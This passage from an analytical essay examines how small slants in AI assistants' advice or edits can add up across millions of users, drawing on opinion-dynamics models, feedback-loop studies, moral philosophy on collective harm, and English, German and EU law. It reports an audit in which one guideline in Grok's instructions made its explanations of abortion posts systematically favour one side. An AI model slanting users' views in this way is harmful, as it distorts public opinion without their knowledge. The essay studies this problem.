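Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and gives a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion, and that the AI moves every post one tenth of the way toward 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55, a shift of 0.05. After reading such posts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. Their next posts therefore start at 0.54, and the AI turns them into 0.586, which brings everyone to about 0.57. The steps get smaller and smaller, and opinions settle where another round would change nothing:

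x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1), which gives x = 0.18/0.28 ≈ 0.64

The population has moved by 0.14, nearly three times as far as one edit moves a post, although the AI never pulled any harder than it did at the start. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, the final shift is the average effect of a single edit multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

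In the example this is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9.

The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections, using the bias they had measured in Gemma's edits. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of the bias. The shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the effect of a single round of edits, and it was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority view. The users' opinions and stubbornness were invented, however, and nobody has checked the prediction against opinions on an actual platform.

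Their last study looked at whether a platform can control the bias. Users of the social network X can press a button to have Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published instructions for this feature on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. For posts in favour, 35% of the statements supported the writer's position and 10% opposed it. For posts against, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

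Much of the gap came from a single guideline instructing Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge "mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed it, they no longer found a clear bias. One sentence in a company's instructions can therefore bias the explanations all its users read. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, and the audit did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

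This work concerns AI that mediates communication between people, so extending it to people who ask an assistant for advice is an inference. The algebra would be the same if, every time people revised their opinions, they took a tenth of the attention they give to others and gave it to an adviser that never changed its view. But someone who asks for advice knows that an AI is answering and can discount what it says, whereas the reader of an edited post probably takes it for a friend's own words. Someone who asks for advice may also ask only once.

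### When models learn from text they have influenced

In that model the AI's own position never changes. Real AI systems are retrained, partly on what people have written with AI help. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) offers a theory of what might follow. In it, users know what they want, such as an abstract in their own style, and decide how much of this to explain to the AI. Explaining more gives a closer result but takes more effort. People with common tastes accept the default, people with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. What people produce with the AI is therefore less varied than their tastes. If the next AI is trained on this output, it will underestimate how much people's tastes differ and will be harder to steer. Some users will no longer find the effort worthwhile, and the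 output will become even less varied.

A simplified calculation shows what this "death spiral" depends on. Let users' tastes have a variance of 1, and let each user give the AI a description of her taste that contains a random error with variance s. The AI combines this description with its general picture of users, in which tastes have variance V. The variance of what it produces, which the next model will take as its V, is:

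V²(1 + s) / (V + s)²

If s is 0.25, the variance falls from 1 to 0.8 in the first generation and eventually settles at about 0.65. If s is 0.5, it falls to 0.67, then to 0.49, and after eight generations it is about 0.01. So the loss of variety is limited when people describe themselves fairly well (s below 1/3), but almost total when they don't.

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps using the AI and tells it no more about what they want than before. Castro and colleagues find that users' choices can slow the spiral, because people who dislike the narrower output either say more about what they want or stop using the AI. Variety can then recover for a while before it shrinks again. But they find that if the AI leans in one direction, users remove only part of that lean from what they write. Their theory covers writing and similar tasks, and it assumes that people's tastes stay fixed.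 If advice also changes what people want, as the studies of slanted writing assistants suggest it might, their resistance could weaken over time.

Beliefs could go through a similar loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group of people who each keep collecting evidence about some quantity and also consult one AI, which learns from all of them. A user tells the AI what she thinks, the AI adds this to its own estimate, and she then hears her own view back as if it were independent confirmation. She becomes more certain, and the AI learns from her added certainty. If the loop is strong enough, this recycled evidence grows faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer. With N − 1 users, this happens when:

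(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

In this formula, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each user's stated certainty, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives to the AI's stated certainty. With 100 users, both weights only need to be above 0.1.

With a billion users, the condition is easy to meet if λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows. But if the AI gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that its certainty reflects the average user's rather than the sum of everyone's, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups get larger. The model also assumes that nobody ever realises the AI is repeating their own views.

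In the first of two tests, the researchers had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on topics such as population decline. The same model played the authority, which learned its views from the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work when language models play both roles, but models may agree with an authority more readily than people do.

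They also measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote in WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over a year. Among users of GPT-4 the variety fell over time, as the hypothesis predicts, but among users of GPT-3.5 it rose. The trend turned downward around each of three updates to the models. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

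Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have brought different tasks to the site as the models changed, and someone who writes to a chatbot about fewer moral topics has not necessarily changed her beliefs. The study also has no direct evidence that the models had learned the ideas from users. It gives some reason to look for a feedback loop, but it is far from showing that any belief has become locked in.

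### What limits the growth?

How far a shift spreads depends heavily on how stubborn people are. In the example with edited posts, everyone gave a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion. With other weights, the same edits have very different effects:

| Weight on original opinion | Effect of one edit on a post | Final shift in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
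| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

When the weight is above about 0.47, the population moves less than a single edit moves a post. People seem to be very stubborn about party politics. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising by American campaigns had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. It found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance. An AI assistant may persuade people more easily than a campaign because it does not belong to a party, but it would probably have much less effect on a vote for president than on the local contests on that Los Angeles ballot.

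Rival sources also weaken the effect. If the AI edits only one post in ten and everyone reads a representative mix, the final shift in the example falls from 0.14 to about 0.02. According to Erikson, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the British local elections of May 2026, so most still relied on other sources.

Many effects fade. If the AI in the example stopped editing posts, people's attachment to their original opinions would reduce the shift by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds only about a tenth would remain. This fading depends on people having an original opinion to return to. Someone who first meets an issue through edited posts may take the shifted view as their starting point.

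An assistant that people consult regularly can also renew an effect before it has faded. If each month's advice moves opinion by c, and a share r of the existing shift survives to the next month, the total shift levels off at:

c / (1 − r)

If 40% of the effect of advice survives from each month to the next, monthly advice eventually adds up to only 1.7 times the effect of one month's advice. If 90% survives, it adds up to ten times that effect. Advice given the night before a vote has little time to fade, whereas Kalla and Broockman found that when campaigns did persuade people months before an election, the effect had usually gone by election day.

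## Can a pattern be wrong when no single conversation is?

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about acts that seem harmless one at a time but do great damage together. The dispute matters for AI advice because anyone who judges each conversation only by its own effects may have to excuse all ten million, however much harm they do together.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer had his own victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel the difference any one turn made, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

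Parfit thinks the torturers are acting just as wrongly as they used to, and he considers two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer causes as much suffering by adding a tiny pain to each of a thousand people as he once did by torturing one. The second, which doesn't depend on imperceptible pain, is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and if the person knows that enough others will act in the same way.

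To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns would produce, and the torturer presses his button anyway. His act has the same effect as on other days, but it is not part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Anyone who thinks he does nothing wrong has to condemn the usual torturers for what they do together. Parfit was inclined to think the lone torturer does act wrongly, but relied on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

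Parfit later dropped the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he judges each act by its own effects. He asks how it could matter whether the earlier pain came from other torturers or from lightning that short-circuited the machines. He also argues that we can't say who belongs to the harmful group without first asking whose acts have real effects, however small.

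According to the draft, concentrated and dispersed effects are morally equivalent if the total is the same. In the job example, talking 200,000 people out of leaving would then be no worse than making ten million people two percentage points less likely to leave, if the same number stay and they lose as much by staying. The person who does the talking may still deserve more blame, because it can take a worse character to harm someone face to face.

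### Does one conversation make a difference after all?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that single acts in such cases matter more than they seem to. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably not affect the next order, but her purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken ordered. If a chicken's suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating one, she should not buy it, even though most such purchases change nothing.

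The torturers' case seems different because no single switch appears to trigger anything. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. A victim asked whether he is in pain will say no when all the switches are off and yes when all thousand are on. If no switch ever changed how he felt, his answer could never change. At least one switch must therefore make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

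Some philosophers doubt that this works in general. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, describes Mark Budolfson's objection that the chance of triggering extra production depends on how supply chains work, and may be so small that the pleasure of the meal outweighs it. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that when a harm has no sharp threshold, there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

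The job example fits Kagan's approach well, because each person either leaves or stays. If the answer makes each person two percentage points less likely to leave, and staying leaves those who change their minds worse off by an average of h, the expected loss per conversation is 0.02h. Over ten million conversations, the expected loss is 200,000h. If the advice harms the people who receive it overall, then the average conversation could be expected to harm the person in it. So as far as consequences go, harmless conversations can add up to a harmful total only if the effect of one conversation depends on the others.

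This happens with the 10,000 voters in the third section, who each had a one in five chance of copying their adviser. When the adviser is wrong, about 2,000 voters copy it, although about 1,670 would be enough to make the majority wrong. Any one conversation then has about a one in three million chance of deciding the verdict. Over all 10,000 conversations these chances add up to only 0.3%, yet together the conversations make the wrong verdict almost certain.

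Kagan's method would condemn these conversations only very weakly. He accepts that, by his standard, a customer does nothing wrong if she somehow knows her purchase won't affect the butcher's order. Parfit discusses a similar case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does. In 1984 Parfit said that each acts wrongly because together they kill him. In the 1988 draft he says that, judged by the facts and not by their intentions, they act wrongly together but neither does individually.

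If that is right, a pattern can be wrong even when no part of it is. Parfit compares this to people who are each weak but together strong. He is less sure that it makes sense to say a group can do wrong, because only individuals make decisions.

### Can an act help without making a difference?

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a short statement of her research, Nefsky (2016) rejects the assumption that an act is useful only if it makes a difference. Many people who vote for a candidate do not expect her to win by one vote but still think that voting does something toward her victory, and Nefsky agrees with them.

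As Asker sets out the view, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way, and might happen partly because enough people do. Asker's example of an act that fails this test is baling water out of a sinking ship when pumps are certain to start in time. The baling may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but there was no chance that the ship would sink.

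Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, does not think that belonging to a group is enough. Nefsky uses another of Parfit's cases, in which thousands of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men in a desert. A woman wonders why she should give up her pint when each man would get only one more drop. Telling her that she would be doing her part does not answer her, because pouring in her pint is a part only if the water helps. Appealing to solidarity does not answer her either, because she could express it by holding up a banner and keep her water.

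Nefsky requires an account to give people a reason that minor inconvenience can't outweigh, apply to the full range of cases and stay connected to the outcome. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account fails these tests, so it is uncertain whether helping without making a difference can carry much moral weight.

On Nefsky's view, a conversation with one voter could help produce the wrong verdict even if the majority would have been wrong without it. In the job example, each security-first answer could help lower the share of people who leave. But Nefsky thinks the duty in such cases is usually to act well often enough. Someone who ought to drive less, for example, does nothing wrong by driving on a particular Sunday. Similarly, an adviser could do nothing wrong by opening with money in any one conversation, yet fail in its duty by doing so in nearly all of them. It could meet the duty by varying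 the order, perhaps at random.

### What changes when one company sets every answer?

Each harmless torturer controls one button and can say that the victims would have suffered anyway. The maker of an assistant lacks this excuse because its response policy affects all ten million conversations. It is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned the switch a thousand times himself and would not be excused on the grounds that no single turn was noticeable.

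We should then judge the choice of policy. That choice changes 200,000 decisions in one example and the verdict of 10,000 voters in the other, so we don't need to look for a trigger or a way of helping without making a difference. Parfit's doubt about groups is also less pressing because, as he notes in the 1988 draft, people credit a group with a decision when its members decide under certain rules, and companies work this way.

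This shows that tiny effects can count, but not that the policy is wrong. Severe pain is bad for the victims whatever the alternative, whereas any way of ordering the job answer will sway some people compared with some other way. Swaying 200,000 people cannot be wrong in itself, or every widely used policy would be wrong. Something else about the policy would have to make its influence undue, and philosophers' work on tiny effects does not identify it.

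Calling the company a single author may also be misleading. Perhaps nobody there decided to put money first, and the habit came from thousands of ratings by people who each slightly preferred the more cautious answer. No single rating noticeably changed the model, so the raters resemble the harmless torturers, though without the malice. But the company chose the training method and, unlike the raters, can test the result.

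Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that the wrong lies in ignoring the risk that one's act will have an effect together with other acts. That criticism applies better to a company that never checks its policy than to a rater who could not have checked it. Parfit's draft similarly bases blame on what a person had reason to believe. A company that had never compared two versions of the job answer could plead ignorance of the shift, at least until it had reason to suspect one, but it could not do so after a large enough experiment.

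Several companies may also follow similar policies, and each could then say that its users would have heard the same thing elsewhere. This excuse is weak when there are only a few companies. Suppose that three companies with equal shares of the 10,000 voters all give the same wrong answer. If any one of them stopped, only about 13% of voters would copy the mistake and about 52% would vote correctly, so each company could change the result. If there were ten equal companies and one stopped, 18% would still copy the mistake and the majority would still be wrong. As with single conversations, no one company could then change the result by itself.

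### When everyone makes the same arbitrary decision

Repetition can also matter to the person on the receiving end. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone. Suppose a company's software rejects an applicant because of a meaningless quirk in the layout of her CV. She loses one opportunity and can apply elsewhere. If every employer in the sector uses the same software, the quirk shuts her out of the whole sector, even though the decision is no more arbitrary than before.

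Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, developed a way to measure this. They compare how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If two employers each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 25% of applicants get two rejections and H is 1. If both reject the same half, 50% get two rejections and H is 2.

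The researchers tested whether shared components increase H, using three datasets common in research on algorithmic fairness. Systems trained on the same data reliably had higher H, and the increase was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, did not always increase H. The effect depended on how the researchers adapted the model.

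These tests show that shared components can make systems fail the same people, but not how often this happens among real employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one supplier of hiring tools, HireVue. But the companies may have adapted the tools or combined them with other information.

Human recruiters also share prejudices, but some are more biased than others. In one study, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about interviews. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter at one firm may therefore meet a fairer one at the next.

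The argument applies less well to advice, because people can decline it. An applicant cannot decline a rejection, but someone advised to think about her savings before resigning can still resign, even if every assistant gives her the same advice.

Being able to decline advice protects people only if they see a reason to decline it. A 24-year-old with no dependants, whose parents would gladly take her back if the new job failed, might ask a second assistant if the first gives her savings too much weight. If the second makes the same mistake, she may take their agreement as confirmation. This part of Creel and Hellman's argument does apply to advice, because a bad fit with one adviser becomes a bad fit with all of them. Declining also does nothing about the advice's effects on other people, so a voter who ignores the adviser still has to live with the majority's verdict.

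### Isn't thinking alike what teaching is for?

Textbooks, encyclopedias and health campaigns also give millions of people the same answer, and the people who write them want readers to agree with it. Campaigns against putting babies to sleep on their fronts changed far more than two decisions in a hundred and saved many lives. If people think alike because they have all learned something true, more variety would only mean that some were still mistaken. It would be strange to call such teaching undue influence, or to think it became wrong once it reached enough people.

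How well this objection works depends on what people converge on. The advice about the job includes facts about a person's savings, guesses about whether the new field will grow, and a view of how much security matters.

The objection is right about settled facts. Simple arithmetic shows how many months a person's savings will last at her current rate of spending, and a second opinion that differed from the first would be wrong. It also makes little difference which company supplies the answer, because any competent adviser would say the same.

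It is hard to know what is settled, as the old advice on babies' sleep showed. That is a good reason to keep testing widely shared advice, but it does not justify giving some people an answer the adviser believes is false.

If the evidence gives approach A a 60% chance of success and approach B a 40% chance, everyone who asks should hear those figures. Their agreement about the odds would then be a form of knowledge. But an answer can move people further than the evidence justifies. Suppose an answer presents A's advantages first and at greater length, and a reader's confidence in A rises from 50% to 75%. The evidence justifies only 10 of those 25 points, and the emphasis accounts for the rest. If millions of people read the answer, they all become overconfident in the same direction.

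Even an accurate answer could lead everyone to choose A, as with Kitcher's chemists. An honest textbook could do the same, so this is hardly an objection to AI advice in particular. The adviser shouldn't exaggerate the case for B to keep some people working on it, because each person is entitled to its best estimate. But it could say that the question is open and that others are getting the same answer, so people can at least take that into account.

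The objection is weakest on matters of value. Two people can agree on all the facts about a job and reasonably differ on whether to leave it, because one cares more about security and the other about interesting work. If an assistant's answer leads both to stay by making them think about money first, they may have become more alike without either learning anything about the job. Even an assistant that knows a great deal about pensions can't infer from that how much a particular person should care about hers.

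Some philosophers believe that questions of value also have true answers, and schools teach children that cruelty is wrong. Many people would say Claude was teaching something true when it gave parents in 12 countries much the same advice about a son who had come out as gay. But people who disagree would not accept that defence, and we can't tell who is right from the number of users who now hold the view. Parents and voters can read a school curriculum and campaign to change it, but it would be much harder for them to campaign against a response policy that they can't read and may not know exists.

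## What does the law count as too much influence?

Courts and parliaments limit influence in two ways. Under the doctrine of undue influence, judges examine the relationship between two people and how one came to sway the other. Media concentration rules limit how much of the public one company can reach, even if everything it broadcasts is true. Benign advice almost automatically passes the undue influence test. Media concentration rules are more likely to restrict it, but so far they apply mainly to television.

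### Influence within a relationship

English courts can cancel a gift or contract if someone made it under another person's undue influence. The leading modern judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). It decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, explained that courts look at how a person's intention to go ahead came about, because the law limits the means people may use to persuade each other.

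He described two forms of unacceptable conduct. One, which lawyers call *actual* undue influence, is overt pressure such as an unlawful threat. In the other, someone gains influence through a relationship and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any visible act of persuasion. Since this is hard to prove, courts often rely on *presumed* undue influence. The person who complains must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely.

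In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one person has influence over the other. They suspect that the influence was undue only if the transaction also needs explaining. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, they would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent.

Influence can be undue even if the person who receives a gift has done nothing wrong. In *Allcard v. Skinner*, an 1887 Court of Appeal case, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given her property to its head. After leaving, she asked for it back. One of the judges, Lord Justice Lindley, found no pressure on her beyond her training, her vows and the rules of the order. He still thought the gifts were open to challenge, partly because nobody independent had told her that the vows had no legal force. She lost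 because she had waited too long to claim.

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the same principle to a retired teacher who gave £297,005, about 92% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who looked after him. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely the teacher's idea. The appeal judges set it aside anyway, because nobody had told him how much he was giving away or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000. They did not think the neighbour had behaved impeccably, but held that the gift would have been set aside even if she had.

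This is hard to reconcile with Lord Nicholls's remark that undue influence means influence someone has misused. The appeal judges answered that once the presumption arises, the court assumes misuse until the recipient disproves it. If a case against an AI company ever reached that point, the company would therefore need more than good intentions as a defence.

An assistant's advice to stay in a secure job would not count as undue influence. Some users may trust an assistant as much as they would a solicitor, but staying in the job is an ordinary decision that needs no explanation, and it involves no gift or contract for a court to cancel. It would be different if an assistant persuaded a trusting user to give most of her savings to the company that made it.

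The requirement that protects Christmas presents also protects slight influence on many people. Each of the 200,000 extra decisions to stay looks unremarkable, and nobody who made one could show that she would otherwise have left.

Even so, the House of Lords set a general rule for banks instead of relying only on individual complaints, because a bank can't find out what a husband said to his wife at home. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take steps to make sure she understands the risk, usually by requiring a solicitor to confirm that he has advised her. The same applies if a husband guarantees his wife's debts, or if the bank knows that the two are an unmarried couple. The judges presumed that only a small minority of wives were being wronged, and accepted that the rule would reduce the risk without removing it. So courts can regulate a general practice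 when they can't inspect each conversation, but the wrong this rule was meant to prevent was still one person's abuse of another's trust.

### Can a second assistant give independent advice?

Independent advice is often the best evidence that someone acted freely, because it can show that she understood the transaction and decided for herself, whatever influence another person had. The adviser does not have to approve of what she plans to do. According to an older judgment that Lord Nicholls quoted, an adviser with no personal interest in the act should explain its nature and consequences.

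A gift may be set aside even if the donor understood it. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a case in which the court refused to restore a gift even though the donor had first seen his own solicitor. *Hammond* quotes a legal textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

Suppose someone checks one assistant's advice with another. The second may explain the risks perfectly well, and if it belongs to a rival company, it has no obvious interest in the decision. It may still make the same mistake. If both are wrong on a share p of yes-or-no questions and their errors have correlation ρ, then whenever the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is:

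p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, the value of a second opinion falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation of errors | Second assistant catches the first one's mistake | Shared answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% |

If the correlation between two advisers is 0.5, a user who believes they are independent will be 94% confident in an answer they agree on, when she should be 86%. If the correlation is 1, their agreement gives her no further evidence that the answer is right.

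In law, an adviser's independence depends on whose interests the adviser serves, so the legal idea does not cover this problem. The House of Lords allowed one solicitor to act for both husband and wife, provided he saw no conflict and advised her with only her interests in mind. The judges thought the cost of a separate solicitor outweighed the benefit. By that standard, a second chatbot might count as independent of the first even if both run on the same model. A court might still reject it as unqualified, because a 1929 judgment that *Hammond* relies on describes the ideal adviser as both independent and "qualified".

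Human solicitors share training and textbooks, so their errors are also correlated to some extent. Correlation matters less when an adviser only has to explain to a woman that she could lose her home under a guarantee than when she asks whether to sign it, because two assistants that weigh security in the same way will tend to give her the same advice.

### When reach alone is the problem

Under German media law, a company may run any number of national television channels unless this gives it *vorherrschende Meinungsmacht*, or dominant power over opinion (official text in Gesetze Bayern, *§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen*). The law presumes such power if the company's channels together reach an average audience share of 30% over a year.

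Audience share is measured by viewing time. If people watched an average of 200 minutes of television a day, 60 of them on one company's channels, that company's share would be 30%. A share of 25% is enough if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities in television and related markets together give it as much influence as a 30% share would.

A company above the limit can't get licences for more channels. The regulator first proposes remedies, such as selling stakes in broadcasters or taking measures to protect diversity. If the company does not agree or fails to act in time, the authorities must revoke licences, without compensation, until the dominance ends. A milder rule requires a general or news channel with a share of only 10% to give airtime to independent third parties.

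All of this applies whether or not the programmes are false, biased or harmful. The reason lies in Germany's constitution, which guarantees freedom of broadcasting. MOM Deutschland's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme* (2025), a legal survey from a project on media ownership, explains that the Federal Constitutional Court infers from this guarantee that lawmakers must organise broadcasting to support the free formation of opinion. Broadcasting should express the opinions in society as broadly and completely as possible, and a dominant company narrows that range.

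Under the rule, regulators don't have to decide which opinions are correct, but they would restrict an excellent broadcaster as readily as a poor one. A company that won 30% of viewers by making the most accurate programmes in the country would face the same presumption as any other company with that share.

Germany therefore already treats reach as a reason to limit influence. But public channels hold more than half of the television audience and have their own rules to ensure balance, so the rule does not limit audience size as such. Two private groups, RTL and ProSiebenSat.1, together have just over 35% (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), so a merger between them would trigger the presumption.

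### Can the German rule cover AI assistants?

The 30% rule does not currently cover AI assistants, however many people use them. Germany's media concentration commission concludes that a law focused on television no longer meets the challenges of digital media, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of its report. *Handlungsempfehlungen GVK Gutachten 2026* (2026), a set of recommendations from the state media authorities (die medienanstalten), calls for merger control that covers all types of media.

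The German states, which are responsible for media law, are working on a reform. In October 2025 their joint broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission, adopted *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025), which lists generative AI among the forces changing how people get information. It calls for a comprehensive reform of media concentration law that would include companies with substantial influence over which content people can find.

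A draft followed in September 2026. It introduces a category called "AI information systems". *Neue Medienwelt, neue Regeln*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes these as services that use other providers' journalism to generate new content tailored to each user. They would have to meet transparency requirements, among other duties. The government of Rhineland-Palatinate, which coordinates the reform, justifies the new rules partly by saying that such systems could increasingly influence which topics people notice and how they interpret them. This is close to a concern about framing.

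The draft would also extend concentration law to the whole "opinion market", including AI providers, according to Coinzeitung's *Digitaler Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2* (2026). A dpa-AFX report and taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* confirm that a reform of concentration law is planned but give less detail about its scope.

In its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026), the digital industry association BVDW welcomed the aim of updating media law. But Coinzeitung reports that the association opposes a new national layer of digital regulation because it fears this would duplicate EU rules.

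The text may still change. wallstreet-online's *KI-Entwurf könnte EU-Debatte beeinflussen* describes it as a discussion draft, open for comments until 13 November 2026, with an evaluation to follow in early 2027. A media treaty needs every state's agreement, and BILDblog's *Staatsvertrag für digitale Medien, Verlorener Zufall, RTL baut ab* quotes a warning that a premier from the far-right AfD in Saxony-Anhalt could block this one.

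In July 2026, after proceedings against Google and Perplexity, regulators took the view that German media law already covers news overviews written by AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Suchmaschinen und Soziale Medien* (2026). Providers that control which links users see would have to explain how they select them. The companies can still appeal, and this duty would not limit how many people any provider reaches.

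To extend the 30% rule to AI assistants, regulators would also have to decide what to measure. Suppose people spend 200 minutes a day watching television and five minutes with an assistant. The assistant has about 2% of that time, but it may answer most of the questions they ask before changing jobs or voting. Regulators could count questions instead of minutes, but then a question about a recipe would count as much as one about an election.

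Concentration law also assumes that different owners bring different views. Five AI companies that each had a fifth of the market would all fall below the threshold. But if all their assistants began the job answer with savings, everyone who asked would get the same lean, as if one company had the whole market.

A reformed rule could still apply to benign advice, because accuracy is not a defence. It would be more likely to apply to answers about politics and current affairs than to the job answer, because the proposed category covers services that draw on other people's journalism. An assistant can ask about someone's savings without using any journalism.

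### Manipulation and reach in EU law

European Union law combines the two tests. Article 5 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems whose subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" materially distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

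The words "group of persons" let regulators look beyond a single user, and a distorting effect is enough even if the company did not intend it. But regulators must still identify a banned technique. The job answer is neither subliminal nor purposefully manipulative, and it would be hard to argue that it appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide, since most users understand their situation better after reading it. So the ban would not cover benign advice, even if that advice had large effects across the population.

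The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives more weight to scale. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Persuasion can count even without deception. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody is using the model for a purpose, and nobody uses the job answer that way.

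The AI Act's general definition of systemic risk is broader. It covers significant effects that can spread at scale and that arise from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to society as a whole. A harmful slant across millions of accurate answers might fit that definition, but a regulator would have to show that the effect was significant and that it came from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

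The Digital Services Act comes closest to a test based on reach. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. At least once a year, these services must assess the risks they pose, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include any foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, even if the content is neither illegal nor false.

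Whether this duty covers an assistant depends on its legal category. The Act was written with social networks and search engines in mind, but *KI im Mediensektor* (2026), an article from the German media authority Landesmedienanstalt Saarland, notes that chatbots and search engines are merging. Google Search and Bing have been on the Commission's list since 2023, so the duty extends to AI answers built into them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. Passing the threshold does not trigger the duty automatically, and the Commission said that autumn that it was assessing whether to designate the service. Designating the search feature would not necessarily settle whether the duty covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

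Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled how slightly biased edits could shift opinion across a network, and concluded that existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with AI that shapes opinion at scale. Even where the Digital Services Act applies, it requires a company to look for harmful effects and reduce them, but leaves it considerable freedom in how. If a designated assistant kept recommending the same two parties, the company would have to consider how this might affect an election, even if each recommendation was defensible. Advice to stay in a job would probably fall outside the duty on civic discourse, however many people it persuaded.

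## Must undue influence be defined at the level of society?

English judges ask how one person came to sway another, and German regulators ask how much of the television audience a company holds. Neither test covers an assistant that tells ten million people to think about their savings first. That could be a gap in the law, or the law could be right to leave such advice alone. It depends on what makes influence undue, and there are at least five plausible standards:

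- Conversation: influence is undue only if a single exchange bypasses someone's judgment, through pressure, deception or manipulation.
- Variety: influence is undue if it makes a population's judgments much more alike than they would be under a stated baseline.
- Concentration: influence is undue if one party could move too large a share of a population's judgments.
- Domination: unchecked power to interfere in people's choices is itself the wrong, even if whoever holds it never uses it.
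- Justifiability: influence is undue if the people it affects, knowing the response policy, could reasonably reject it.

### How can anyone measure the power to move people?

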